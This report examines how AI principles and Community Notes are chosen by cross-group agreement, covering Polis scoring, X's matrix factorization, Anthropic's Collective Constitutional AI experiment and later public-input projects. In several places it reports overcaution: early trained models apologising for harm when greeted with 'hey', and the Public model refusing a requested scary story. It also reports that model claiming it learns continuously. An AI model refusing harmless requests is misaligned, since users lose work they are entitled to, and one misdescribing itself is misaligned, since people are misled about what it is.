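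Blair and colleagues propose averaging a statement's score over many divisions of the voters instead of using a single grouping. Each of the other statements provides one division, between people who approve of it and people who don't. Bayrou came first under both main versions of this method, and the rankings changed much less as more votes went missing than they did with a single grouping. The drawback is that organisers can no longer name two groups and report how many people in each agreed.

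Even if the voters are grouped correctly, scores near the cut-off are uncertain. Each statement in Anthropic's experiment received about 139 votes on average. If the two groups voted in proportion to their reported sizes, a typical statement had about 90 votes from one and 49 from the other. If 85% of the voters in each group agreed, and those voters were random samples of their groups, the 95% range for the GAC would be roughly 0.62 to 0.83. The median score was close to the cut-off, so many statements could have fallen on the other side of it with a different sample of votes.

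Requiring a minimum number of votes from each group would prevent the worst errors. Flater distinguishes a vote that shows there is no consensus from a null result, where too few people took part to show anything. A statement with five votes has a null result, so organisers should neither accept it nor report that the public rejected it.

For the rest, organisers could accept a statement if its whole range lies above the cut-off, reject it if the whole range lies below, and put the others to a second vote. With 400 votes from each of two groups, the range around a score of 0.72 would shrink to about 0.04 either way. For 60 borderline statements, that would take 48,000 votes, more than Anthropic collected in its experiment. Without collecting more votes, organisers could redraw the participants at random many times, regroup them, recalculate the scores and record how often each statement makes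 the list. This also shows how much the result depends on the grouping, but it can't replace missing votes.

A second vote also helps correct for inflated scores. When scores are noisy, picking the highest favours statements that happened to reach sympathetic voters, so their first scores will tend to exaggerate their support. Konya and colleagues asked the peacebuilders to vote again on the final wording and reported the approval rates from that vote.

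## How Community Notes scores agreement without fixed groups

Community Notes places every rater on a continuous scale of viewpoints, then scores a note by how much more support it gets than those viewpoints would predict. Polis and Remesh instead score a statement by comparing its approval in separate groups.

### From a proposal to a visible note

A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. During the pilot, Twitter began requiring newcomers to show that they could rate other people's notes reliably before writing their own.

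The software then gives each note one of three statuses, which X's Community Notes team describes in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Only notes that are "Currently Rated Helpful" appear under the post for everyone. The other statuses are "Currently Rated Not Helpful" and "Needs More Ratings", which means raters have not reached a consensus. In practice a note needs about ten ratings to become Helpful and five to become Not Helpful.

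The name of the third status is misleading. Many of these notes lack ratings, but R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that others have dozens, most of them positive, and stay hidden because the support comes mainly from one side. Only about a tenth of the notes people propose on X become visible.

### Separating a note's support from its raters' viewpoints

The scoring method is matrix factorization, which explains a table of ratings by a few hidden numbers for each rater and each item. Wojcik and colleagues coded a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicted each rating like this:

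predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The overall mean reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and the rater intercept is higher for more lenient raters. Viewpoints can be positive or negative, and the product of the rater's and the note's viewpoints raises the prediction when their signs match and lowers it when they differ. The note intercept is the support that these other terms don't explain, and it serves as the note's score. It can also be read as the approval the model expects from a rater with a viewpoint of zero, compared with the average note.

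The software has no information about anyone's politics. It estimates all the numbers together, adjusting them until its predictions are close to the ratings people gave. Two raters who keep approving of the same notes therefore end up near each other on the scale. The scale represents whatever division best explains the ratings, which may or may not be left against right. Unlike Polis, the model doesn't fill in missing ratings with averages.

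Wojcik and colleagues gave each rater a single viewpoint number. Adding a second made the results harder to interpret and reduced the error on ratings held back for testing only slightly, from 0.076 to 0.073. With only one number, however, the model may largely miss disagreements unrelated to the main one. If raters divide mostly by party, for example, a note that offends religious people in both parties could still appear to have support across opposing groups.

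### Why the intercepts carry a heavier penalty

A note that 20 like-minded people call helpful might be a good note, or it might just flatter their side. The formula can account for the ratings either way, by a high note intercept or by a strong note viewpoint. To make the model prefer the second explanation, Wojcik and colleagues added penalties to the quantity it minimises. For each rating, that quantity is:

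(actual − predicted)² + 0.15 × (mean² + rater intercept² + note intercept²) + 0.03 × (rater viewpoint² + note viewpoint²)

The model is fitted with a penalty on large numbers, and the penalty is five times as heavy for an intercept as for a viewpoint of the same size. Suppose the mean is 0.5, every rater of a note has a viewpoint of +1, and all of them call it helpful. The model has to raise its prediction by 0.5 to match them. It incurs the smallest total penalty by putting about 0.42 into the note's viewpoint and 0.08 into its intercept. With equal penalties, the intercept would be 0.25, and a note that only one side had rated would get three times the score.

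When support comes from both sides, the note's viewpoint can't explain it. Giving the note a stronger viewpoint would improve the predictions for raters at +1 but worsen them for raters at −1, so the intercept has to rise despite the heavier penalty on it. Wojcik and colleagues chose that penalty because they thought showing a bad note did more damage than failing to show a good one.

The effect on the ranking is easiest to see with the penalties and rater intercepts set aside. The mean is again 0.5, and of 100 raters, 80 have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1:

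| Note | Approval among the 80 | Approval among the 20 | Total approval | Note viewpoint | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 100% | 50% | 90% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Note A has more supporters than note B, but A scores 0 because its viewpoint accounts for all of its support above the mean. B scores higher because its support is unrelated to viewpoint.

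Note C shows how this score differs from the ones in the previous section. In this simple case, the intercept is the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus the mean. The two sides count equally even though one is four times as large. B and C tie because higher approval on one side fully makes up for lower approval on the other. Polis's product would put B ahead (0.56 against 0.50), and the minimum would put it further ahead (0.75 against 0.50). Restoring the penalties lowers both intercepts to about 0.2 and keeps them almost equal. Community Notes therefore gives a low score to a note that only one side supports, but penalizes uneven support from both sides fairly lightly.

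### Thresholds and added checks

In 2022, Twitter provisionally labeled a note Helpful if its intercept was at least 0.40 and Not Helpful if it was −0.08 or below. It then kept only raters whose early ratings matched these labels at least 66% of the time, applied a further test to those who had written notes, and ran the whole calculation again. The filters removed about half the raters.

X has since added rules on top of the intercept. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a revision of the public guide to the algorithm, describes one about accuracy. Raters can mark a note as incorrect, and if surprisingly many do so among those the model predicts are unlikely to, the note needs a higher score or can't be shown at all.

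Another rule does use a kind of group. The software sorts a note's raters by whether their viewpoint is above or below zero. The note becomes Not Helpful if each side has at least three raters and an average rating of 0.4 or less, and the mean of the two averages is 0.3 or less. This is in effect a bridging criterion for rejection, since both sides must rate the note poorly. X can use it without deciding how many groups exist because zero splits the scale in two.

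X also runs the model separately on different sets of ratings. One version covers countries where Community Notes is well established, another covers places where it is newer, and others cover single topics. A single-topic version can detect a division among raters that differs from the usual one.

### The Birdwatch experiment

Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm on Twitter users who had not taken part in Birdwatch. They randomly assigned people to one of three conditions. Some saw a potentially misleading tweet alone, and others saw it with a note. The researchers asked people in both of these conditions whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. The rest saw the tweet with the note and judged how helpful the note was.

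A survey in December 2021, with 7,387 respondents and 38 notes, compared matrix factorization with the older rule that required 84% of ratings to be helpful. Compared with people who saw no note, people who saw notes chosen by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet, and people who saw notes chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely. But Twitter used this survey to pick its algorithm, and choosing the best performer this way usually overstates its effect a little. In April 2022, with 15,935 respondents and 46 new notes, the reduction for matrix factorization was 26%. That survey included no notes chosen by the old rule, so only the December survey compares the two methods directly.

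The evidence on helpfulness matters more for bridging. In December, 47% of Republicans found the notes chosen by matrix factorization at least somewhat helpful, compared with 35% for notes chosen by the old rule. Among Democrats, the figures were 75% and 71%. The larger gain came from the party that liked the notes less, which is encouraging, but the margin of error on the 47% was 12 points either way, so chance could account for much of the gain.

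The April survey also makes it possible to compare a learned division with a declared one, a check that organisers of a Polis vote could make too. The algorithm had selected notes that raters across its own scale found helpful. Among survey respondents, 78% of Democrats agreed that the notes were helpful, but only 48% of Republicans did. The notes would therefore score 0.48 under the minimum-approval rule with parties as the groups. They had been selected as "helpful to people with different viewpoints" but did not have majority approval in both parties, though at least 70% of each party found them either helpful or neutral.

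Twitter also ran a trial on the live platform in the summer of 2022. Users who could see notes liked and retweeted the annotated posts roughly 28% to 34% less than a control group did. This is good evidence that notes affect behaviour, but every note those users saw had passed the bridging rule, so the trial can't show that bridging was the reason.

### Later evidence on accuracy and trust

The survey was not designed to test whether notes were true. Before the April wave, the researchers removed three of 103 high-scoring notes to avoid passing on their factual errors to respondents. Raters with different politics can evidently agree on something false, though it seems to be uncommon. Miller and colleagues report that Allen and colleagues later judged 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 and vaccines to be entirely accurate. Vaccines are politically divisive, which makes the result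 more impressive, but notes about them can also cite an unusually large body of research. The figure may be lower for breaking news.

The accuracy of visible notes also gives little information about the falsehoods that never receive one. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reported that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found no visible note on 93.1% of the false midterm claims it examined.

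Miller and colleagues cite work by Drolsbach and colleagues, who found that people trusted fact-checks more when they came as Community Notes than as generic warnings that a post was misleading. The advantage came from the notes' explanations, which were specific to the post. This supports giving reasons, which professional fact-checkers can also do. The finding doesn't show whether readers trust notes more because people with opposing views approved them.

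### Meta's version and AI writers

Meta has also adopted the idea, replacing third-party fact-checking in the United States with notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta started with X's open-source algorithm, and its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) describes a score that combines separate measures of helpfulness and consensus. Mündges (2026) reports in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that by September 2026 the company had 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 published notes, and had begun tests in 16 Latin American countries.

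AI programs now write many of the Community Notes that readers see on X. X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025, and they wrote 7.4% of proposed notes over the next seven months, according to the R Street Institute. By June 2026, a single system, X's own Community Writer, accounted for 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those rated Helpful. DiResta (2026) points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs the six AI accounts that dominate the program.

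People still do all the rating, so the bridging rule applies to AI notes as it does to any other. But X trained one of the models behind the Community Writer on notes that raters had found helpful, and the system deletes notes that early ratings suggest will fail. This could make AI notes more likely to be rated helpful without making them more accurate. Accuracy studies from the years when people wrote nearly all the notes can't rule this out.

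### Facts and norms

An organiser could apply the same model to votes on AI principles. After Twitter dropped the least active raters and the notes with the fewest ratings, the Birdwatch data had about 38 ratings per rater and 18 per note. Anthropic's experiment had about 38 votes per participant and 139 per statement, so there is enough data. Anyone could use the published votes to calculate an intercept for each statement and see which statements move in the ranking. Probably few would, because the two groups in that experiment were not far apart, and when viewpoint explains little of the voting, the intercept ranks statements much as total approval does.

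A vote on AI principles should not copy the Community Notes filter that excludes raters who often disagree with a note's eventual status. The filter is defensible if those raters are poor judges of notes, but in a vote on values it would remove dissenters and make the public look more united than it is.

The evidence that notes are accurate does not apply to principles either. Allen and colleagues could compare a note about vaccines with medical research, but there is no similar way to check whether an AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. Experts might predict what would happen if it did, but people could accept every prediction and still disagree about whether the result was good. Agreement between opponents on a principle therefore has to be valuable in itself, whereas their agreement on a note is useful partly because it tends to indicate that the note is true.

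Opponents can also agree more easily on a note than on a principle for an AI model, because they can accept a sourced correction without giving up much. In the Birdwatch surveys, notes made people less likely to agree with a tweet's claim but had no clear effect on whether they called the tweet accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some readers accepted the correction but still felt that the tweet expressed a larger truth. A principle for an AI model often concerns that larger issue, where people have more to give up.

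The contrast is a matter of degree. Raters judge a note's tone and relevance as well as its facts, and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, found that some notes during the US midterms were not fact checks. Some principles also depend heavily on evidence. For example, whether an AI should tell a user with chest pain to seek urgent care is mostly a medical question, and a doctor could correct a badly worded statement before anyone voted on it.

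The design of the Birdwatch survey transfers best. Organisers could show people who had not voted both the principles selected by the bridging rule and those chosen by total approval, then ask which list they prefer and what their politics are. If the bridging rule had worked, the party that liked the total-approval list less than the other party did should prefer the bridged list.

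## Collective Constitutional AI from first vote to trained model

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) carried out the whole procedure, from recruiting voters to testing a model trained on the principles those voters endorsed. The voting rule determined only part of the outcome, because the organisers had to make their own decisions at almost every step. Huang and colleagues published an unusually candid account of those decisions.

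### Recruiting the voters

PureSpectrum, a survey company, recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers relied on the company's demographic data, so they could not match the sample by race.

Huang and colleagues admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without this filter had produced a lot of spam and off-topic text. The researchers assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But someone who used ChatGPT at work and never talked about it could not take part. The voters resembled the adult population in age and income, but they were all interested enough in AI to read about it and discuss it. They may have agreed about chatbots more than the wider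 public would have, which would make cross-group agreement look easier to find than it is.

The team built a prototype on All Our Ideas, a platform where people choose between pairs of ideas. Just before launch, the team switched to Polis, mainly because Anthropic and CIP had both worked with its developers before. All Our Ideas ranks ideas by how often people prefer them to others and doesn't sort voters into groups, so without the switch the experiment might have had no bridging criterion.

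### Collecting and moderating the statements

In the instructions, the organisers told participants that the rules would be used to direct a chatbot's behaviour, and that they could finish after voting on 40 of them. Participants could add their own statements only after 30 votes, a change to standard Polis that reduced duplicates and nonsense. The 21 seed statements were also meant to improve submissions, since participants in pilots without them were often confused about what to write.

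Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people is an average of 38. Part of the gap may come from mixing raw and cleaned data. The published group sizes of 708 and 386, 1,094 people in total, come from the raw data and include participants whom the researchers later removed as invalid. If the vote total also includes those participants' votes, the average is 35. The researchers may also have mistakenly divided the votes by the number of statements instead of people, which gives 34. None of the later results depends on this average.

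CIP moderated the statements without Anthropic, using criteria the two organisations had set beforehand, and kept 275, or about a quarter. Moderators rewrote statements where they could, for example turning "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about how the AI should treat users. They removed statements that were hateful, duplicated or unintelligible, or that concerned what the product could do rather than how it should behave. One rejected statement would have barred people with criminal records from using AI. Huang and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of these decisions. Leaving the moderation to CIP at least meant that Anthropic, whose model was at stake, did not decide which individual statements to drop.

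### From 275 statements to 75 principles

Polis divided the voters into two opinion groups, and the researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus (GAC). The scores averaged 0.64, with a median of 0.70.

The researchers also calculated a polarisation index for each statement:

PI = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|

The index is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when equal numbers agree and disagree. The median was 0.25, the score of a statement with 80% agreeing, 5% disagreeing and 15% passing. Huang and colleagues took this as a sign that participants broadly agreed about how chatbots should behave. That seems right for the voters as a whole, but the index pools all votes, so it can miss differences between groups. If 96% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller group agreed with a statement and everyone else disagreed, the index would be about 0.26, close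 to the median, but the GAC would be only 0.67.

That statement would have missed the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers set the cut-off to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, which they called the Standard constitution, rather than by deciding how much agreement should be enough. They counted 95 distinct ideas in its 58 principles. Two people then independently split the public's statements into distinct ideas and settled their differences by discussion. The team went down the GAC ranking until it had 95 ideas, and the score at that point became the cut-off. Since the median score was 0.70, fewer than half of the 275 statements passed.

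The team matched the number because Anthropic knew that its training method worked with a constitution of that length and density, and they did not want to risk a very different one. Huang and colleagues say they could have matched the number of principles instead, which would have given a shorter list and a higher cut-off. In their first write-up, they said they had kept the statements that passed a threshold of consensus in both groups, and a reader could easily take this to mean that they had fixed the threshold first. Matching the length was sensible for an experiment meant to compare two models. It would be hard to defend in a constitution presented as having public authority, because the length of the company's own document determined how much agreement the public's ideas needed.

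Three people then merged statements that made the same point, again working independently before they compared results. For instance, they combined three statements about racism and sexism into one principle. Merging mattered because the model that grades responses in Constitutional AI applies one principle at a time, so an idea that appears in five principles influences training about five times as often as one that appears in a single principle. The team didn't want an idea to gain weight just because several participants had submitted it without seeing each other's versions.

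Huang and colleagues were not sure that merging the duplicates was the right choice, and thought that leaving them in might have preserved majority opinion better. Merging also produced principles that nobody had voted on as a whole, although both groups had endorsed the parts. The researchers did not weight the principles by support, so one with a GAC of 0.96 counted no more in training than one that had barely qualified at 0.73.

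Finally, the researchers put each statement into the form that Anthropic's training method normally uses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They changed as little else as they could, but the template alone alters the meaning. A response can meet the original standard by being respectful, whereas the principle favours the more respectful of two responses even when both are already respectful. A voter could easily support the statement and have doubts about the principle. The team considered a template that quoted each statement unchanged and asked for the response most consistent with it, but decided to keep to a style that it knew worked.

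Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the 75 principles that resulted.

### Training the two models

Anthropic trained two models the same size as Claude Instant, its smaller commercial model at the time. It trained the Public model using the 75 public principles and the Standard model using Anthropic's own 58. Both had the same initial training text, human feedback on helpfulness, prompts, number of training steps and random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training. Huang and colleagues included Claude Instant 1.2 only to check that their training had worked, because it had product features that the other two lacked.

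For each prompt, the grader compares two responses and picks the one that fits a principle better. A separate preference model learns to predict both these choices and human judgements of helpfulness. The chatbot then learns to produce responses that the preference model scores highly.

A principle can therefore affect the model only if it is relevant to the training prompts. Both models trained on Anthropic's existing set of harmful prompts, which suited the company's constitution better than the public's. A principle about accessibility for disabled people, for example, is little help in choosing between responses to a prompt that asks how to break into a car. Huang and colleagues called the shared prompts "likely a mistake" that they had noticed too late to correct. Using them probably made the Public model more like the Standard model than it would have been with prompts suited to its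 own principles.

During training, the team also had to decide how much weight to give the harmlessness data. The first versions of both models responded to "hey" by apologising for previous responses that were inappropriate and harmful, because the preference model rewarded harmlessness far more than helpfulness. Guided by human evaluations, the team reduced the weight of the harmlessness data until the models were less annoying. The voters had asked for an AI that was both helpful and harmless, but they had no say in this setting, which strongly influenced the balance between the two.

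Huang and colleagues doubted that they could have trained the models without close help from the people who invented the training method. A city or charity could run the vote itself, but in 2023 it would have needed a developer's cooperation to train a model on the result.

### How the two constitutions compared

The researchers gave each principle a one- or two-word tag and looked for tags the two lists shared. They estimated that the lists' concepts overlapped by roughly 50%. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and it encouraged good behaviour more often than it forbade bad behaviour. Anthropic's list had about a dozen principles on an AI's own desires, identity and power, a subject the public's list mentioned only a few times.

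Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, points out that 50% overlap also means 50% divergence. Abiri, a law professor who wants the public to help draft AI constitutions, reads the figure as evidence that the public would choose differently from the company. The figure is too rough to be strong evidence either way, since it depends on how broadly the researchers defined their tags.

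The seed statements also raised the overlap. Five of the seven seeds based on Anthropic's principles reappear almost word for word in the public constitution. One concerns the human rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment, and Anthropic quotes it as an example of a public principle that resembles its own. Participants in both groups endorsed the statement, so it belongs on the list, but it resembles Anthropic's principle because the researchers based it on that principle. In all, at least nine of the 21 seeds survived in recognisable form, so the seeds had more influence than Huang and colleagues expected. None of the eight seeds that they had tagged as potentially controversial survived intact.

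### How the two models compared

The researchers ran two standard tests of ability, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They also asked paid raters to chat with two models at once and choose the response they preferred, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. They used these choices to calculate Elo scores, ratings best known from chess, with Claude Instant 1.2 fixed at zero.

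| Test | Standard model | Public model | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, share correct | 72.4% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K, share correct | 85.2% | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness, Elo | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 0 |
| "Harmfulness", Elo | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

Changing the constitution made no real difference to ability or helpfulness. The last row is labeled "Harmfulness" in the paper, which would make the Standard model the more harmful of the two, but in the text Huang and colleagues call the same scores "harmlessness", which would make it the less harmful. They then conclude that people found the Standard model slightly more *helpful*. Most likely, the row shows harmlessness and both the label and the word "helpful" are errors, which would mean the Standard model was slightly less harmful.

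The 22-point Elo gap is small, meaning raters would prefer the higher-scoring model about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues describe the difference as only just statistically significant, and two equally good models would differ by that much in about one in six sets of 500 comparisons. Still, it is the only result in the table that may count against the public's constitution, and the earlier accounts left it out. The October 2023 write-up reported no significant differences in Elo scores, and in a policy memo that December, Huang and colleagues called the models equally helpful and harmless.

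#### Bias

The clearest difference was on BBQ, a test of social bias. Its questions describe a situation without giving enough information to answer. For example, a question might mention an old person and a young person, then ask which was forgetful. A model shows bias if it tends to pick the person who fits the stereotype. The Public model had lower bias than the Standard model on all nine dimensions tested, which included age, religion, race and disability. It also had lower bias than Claude Instant 1.2 on six of the nine.

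The improvement was largest for disability and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain the result for disability. That is plausible, but the model may also have learned to stick to facts and avoid taking sides. Such a model would do well on all nine dimensions, because the unbiased answer to these questions is that there is no way to know. This would fit the overall pattern better than a principle about disability does. The improvement would still be an effect of the public's constitution, though of a different part of it.

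Huang and colleagues also produced only one finished model for each constitution. Repeating the training several times with different random seeds would show how much bias scores vary by chance. They called the difference clear but small.

#### Political opinions

OpinionQA puts questions from US opinion surveys to a model and measures how closely its answers match those of different groups of Americans. The Public model's scores were 2 to 3 percentage points lower than the Standard model's for every group from very conservative to very liberal, even though its constitution came from a representative sample.

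Huang and colleagues attribute the Public model's lower OpinionQA scores to refusals. The model more often declined to give an opinion, probably because its principles required impartiality, and few people answer a survey that way. If so, the scores reflect a flaw in the test more than in the model, because OpinionQA penalises a model for withholding its opinions, as the participants had asked it to do.

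The models' political tilt is more relevant to cross-group endorsement. Both models' answers were closer to liberals' than to conservatives', by a small but statistically significant margin. The public's constitution did not measurably change this, even though both opinion groups had endorsed its principles. That isn't very surprising, since nobody knows whether the opinion groups were related to left and right, and a few dozen general principles may be too weak to shift political leanings a model picked up from its training text.

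#### Sample conversations

Two of the researchers read both constitutions and wrote prompts they thought would bring out the differences. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model said it had no view on such a controversial claim. When asked whether to ban dogfights to the death, the Public model answered yes and the Standard model changed the subject. Most readers would probably prefer the Public model's answers to both.

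Some of the other examples reflect less well on the Public model. It refused to tell a scary story about death, apparently because of a principle that favours the response that is "least scary". Whoever proposed that an AI shouldn't be scary may well have been thinking of threats, and perhaps wouldn't have minded a ghost story on request. Another principle favours responses that indicate learning from mistakes. The Public model told a user that it was continuously learning and improving, whereas the Standard model answered, more accurately, that its knowledge came from its initial training.

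Examples like these can show that the constitutions made some difference, but not how often, because the researchers wrote the prompts to produce differences. They also show how hard it is to judge whether a model follows a principle. Huang and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with a principle against giving information without high confidence in it, and counted the Public model's response as agreement. That response began by endorsing accuracy, but then argued that withholding information because of low confidence could limit transparency, which is close to the opposite of what the principle requires.

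### What the researchers left unmeasured

No test in the experiment measured how closely the Public model followed the 75 principles. The design of BBQ and the Elo comparisons did not depend on what the public had asked for. A more direct test would be to write prompts to which each principle applies and have people judge which model's response fits the principle better, without knowing which model wrote which. Huang and colleagues say future work should develop a measure of this kind.

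The researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, such as when the most helpful response is not the least harmful. They suspect that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it, and suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour before they vote. Letting participants discuss the statements might also have produced more considered views.

The sample was small and entirely American. The researchers decided not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups. Those are respectable reasons, but the decision limits what they can conclude. Huang and colleagues suggest that the high level of agreement could mean that public participation in AI can "transcend partisan divides", but they did not test this by comparing the votes of Democrats and Republicans.

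No one went back to the participants either. The researchers argue that low polarisation reduces the risk of some subgroup rejecting the principles. They could have tested this fairly easily by showing members of both opinion groups the finished constitution and some responses from the trained model, then asking whether they accepted the constitution.

### The missing majority-vote model

The Public and Standard models differed only in their constitutions, so the constitutions probably explain consistent differences in behaviour. But the constitutions differed in several ways. Members of the public wrote most of the Public constitution, while Anthropic's staff compiled the Standard one. The Public constitution was also longer and less repetitive than Anthropic's, which used the word "harmless" six times. The cross-group filter was another difference, and the experiment cannot separate its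 effect from those of the others.

To isolate the filter's effect, the researchers would have needed a third model. They could have ranked the same 275 statements by total agreement, taken the top 95 ideas, and merged, reworded and trained on them as they did for the Public model. Any difference between the two models would then have come from the filter, apart from chance variation in training. Without that comparison, the lower bias scores are evidence for using this public constitution instead of Anthropic's, but not for choosing principles by cross-group agreement instead of by majority vote.

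The filter would have excluded a statement that only the larger group supported, because its group-aware consensus (GAC) would have been close to zero despite its majority. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) therefore misstates the selection rule when it describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority", in which the principles that most participants choose govern the model.

It may still be close to right about the outcome, however. When two groups mostly agree, the filter only affects the choice between statements with similar overall support. A statement with 86% support in each group has a GAC of 0.74 and passes. The earlier example, with 96% support in the larger group and 70% in the smaller, fails even though its overall support is slightly higher, at 87%. The filter affected the constitution only to the extent that the real list contained pairs like this near the cut-off.

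Anyone could use the published votes to count the ideas on which the rankings by total agreement and by GAC differ. If both rankings selected the same 95 ideas, the filter had no effect, and a majority-vote model would have been identical to the Public model. If they differed by three or four ideas, the general tests in this experiment would almost certainly not be sensitive enough to detect the effect, and a researcher would do better to write prompts about those ideas. A consultation on a more divisive question, or with groups that were further apart to begin with, would be a fairer test of the filter.

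### What reached Claude

CIP called the experiment a success, though it was more enthusiastic about the process than about the resulting model. It hoped that communities would use similar methods to train models for their own needs and that large developers would adopt the methods too.

Anthropic decided which of the 75 principles from the public's vote to use, and it adopted one. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that the company added an instruction to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, and that this lowered stereotype bias. Most of the other principles were still those Anthropic had published in May 2023.

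According to Abiri, the much longer constitution of January 2026 neither mentions the experiment nor uses its lessons. Abiri argues that the company ignored its own evidence that public input was feasible and in some respects produced better results. The experiment is good evidence of feasibility, since a thousand people supplied a usable set of principles and training on them barely reduced the model's ability. The evidence for better results is weaker, consisting mainly of a small improvement on one test of bias. Abiri's more fundamental objection, that a company's careful reasoning cannot substitute for public authority, doesn't depend on which model scored higher.

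## Later attempts to find or write principles that opposed groups accept

Since the Anthropic experiment, some projects have looked among statements written by the public for ones that opposing groups accept, while others have had a language model write new text that those groups are likely to accept. Unlike the public's statements, the generated text may express a position that nobody held before reading it. The two approaches overlap in practice, because organisers who find agreed statements often use a model to turn them into polished principles.

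### Guidelines drafted on Remesh

Konya and colleagues took part in an OpenAI programme on democratic input in 2023. They used Remesh to draft guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Each subject took about two weeks, cost roughly $10,000 and involved 1,500 or 1,600 Americans in three separate dialogues.

In the first dialogue, 250 to 300 people learned about the issue, wrote responses and voted on each other's. The organisers ranked each response by its approval in the demographic group that liked it least, and GPT-4 turned the top ones into draft clauses. The organisers then chose which clauses to keep, and experts revised them. A second group of the same size commented on the draft. Finally, 1,000 new participants read arguments for and against the guidelines and voted.

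Overall support was 75% for the medical guidelines, 78% for those on vaccines and 81% for those on wars. Each set had the support of at least 70% of every demographic group, and at least 72% of Democrats, of Republicans and of independents. This is better evidence of cross-party agreement than Anthropic's experiment, because Konya and colleagues knew people's parties and asked them about the finished text. They offered the guidelines as a proof of concept and did not train a model on them.

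The ranking could not produce a coherent policy by itself. In one set of results on vaccines, an estimated 55% of participants agreed that the AI should rely heavily on sources such as the World Health Organization, and the same share agreed that it should avoid the topic altogether. At least a tenth of participants must have agreed with both, so someone had to choose between them. The cross-group rule applied only to the raw responses. Clauses in the final text did not need a minimum level of support, and one had 63%.

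### Voting on goals and leaving the rules to experts

In *Chain of Alignment* (2024), Konya, Ovadya and colleagues argued that a vote on how an AI should behave mixes judgements about goals with judgements about how to achieve them. Two people may both want a chatbot to keep a suicidal user alive, but if one expects a blunt warning to help and the other expects it to backfire, they will vote differently on a rule about warnings. The researchers therefore asked the public to vote on goals and asked experts to work out which rules would achieve them.

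They tested this on three kinds of mental health question, ranging from general information to emergencies, with about 600 Americans and seven mental health experts. In the first of two dialogues, participants wrote more than 1,000 statements about outcomes they wanted or feared and values the chatbot should respect. Only about ten of the roughly 300 participants voted on each statement, so a model predicted the remaining 97% or so of the votes. GPT-4 combined the statements with estimated approval above roughly 50% in every demographic group, and the experts revised the result.

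About 300 people then voted on the revised goals. A goal passed if more than 75% of all participants and more than 66% of the least favourable group supported it. The researchers call these thresholds somewhat arbitrary. Overall, 96% to 98% of participants supported each final set, as did at least 92% of every group.

The experts wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of question. For example, the goal that a user in crisis should avoid impulsive actions led to a rule against unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as telling someone to leave their partner. The experts also judged whether each rule would help or hinder each goal. A rule's score was the share who said it would help minus the share who said it would hinder, averaged over the goals. If five of seven experts thought a rule would help a goal and one thought it would hinder it, the rule scored 0.57 for that goal. The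 average score across all rules was 0.35, so the experts often doubted that a rule would make a difference or disagreed about its effect.

A language model then graded chatbot responses against the rules, giving more weight to rules with higher scores. On 65 responses, its grades correlated closely with experts' judgements of how well the responses served the goals (0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A developer could use such grades to train a model or check one before release, though Konya and colleagues did neither.

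The near-unanimous support was only for the goals. The public never voted on the rules, some of which involve values as well as predictions. People who agree that a user should avoid impulsive actions may still disagree about whether a chatbot should ever tell someone to leave a violent partner. The sample was also unusually friendly to AI, since only 19% were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 52% in a 2023 national survey.

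### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, and explained their choices. They did not read the Model Spec or propose rules for it.

OpenAI had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Disagreement was most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

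OpenAI then used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a model suggested a change to the Spec and tested whether the change brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher drafted changes after reading the responses, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, such as the value participants would place on recognising indirect signs of suicidal intent.

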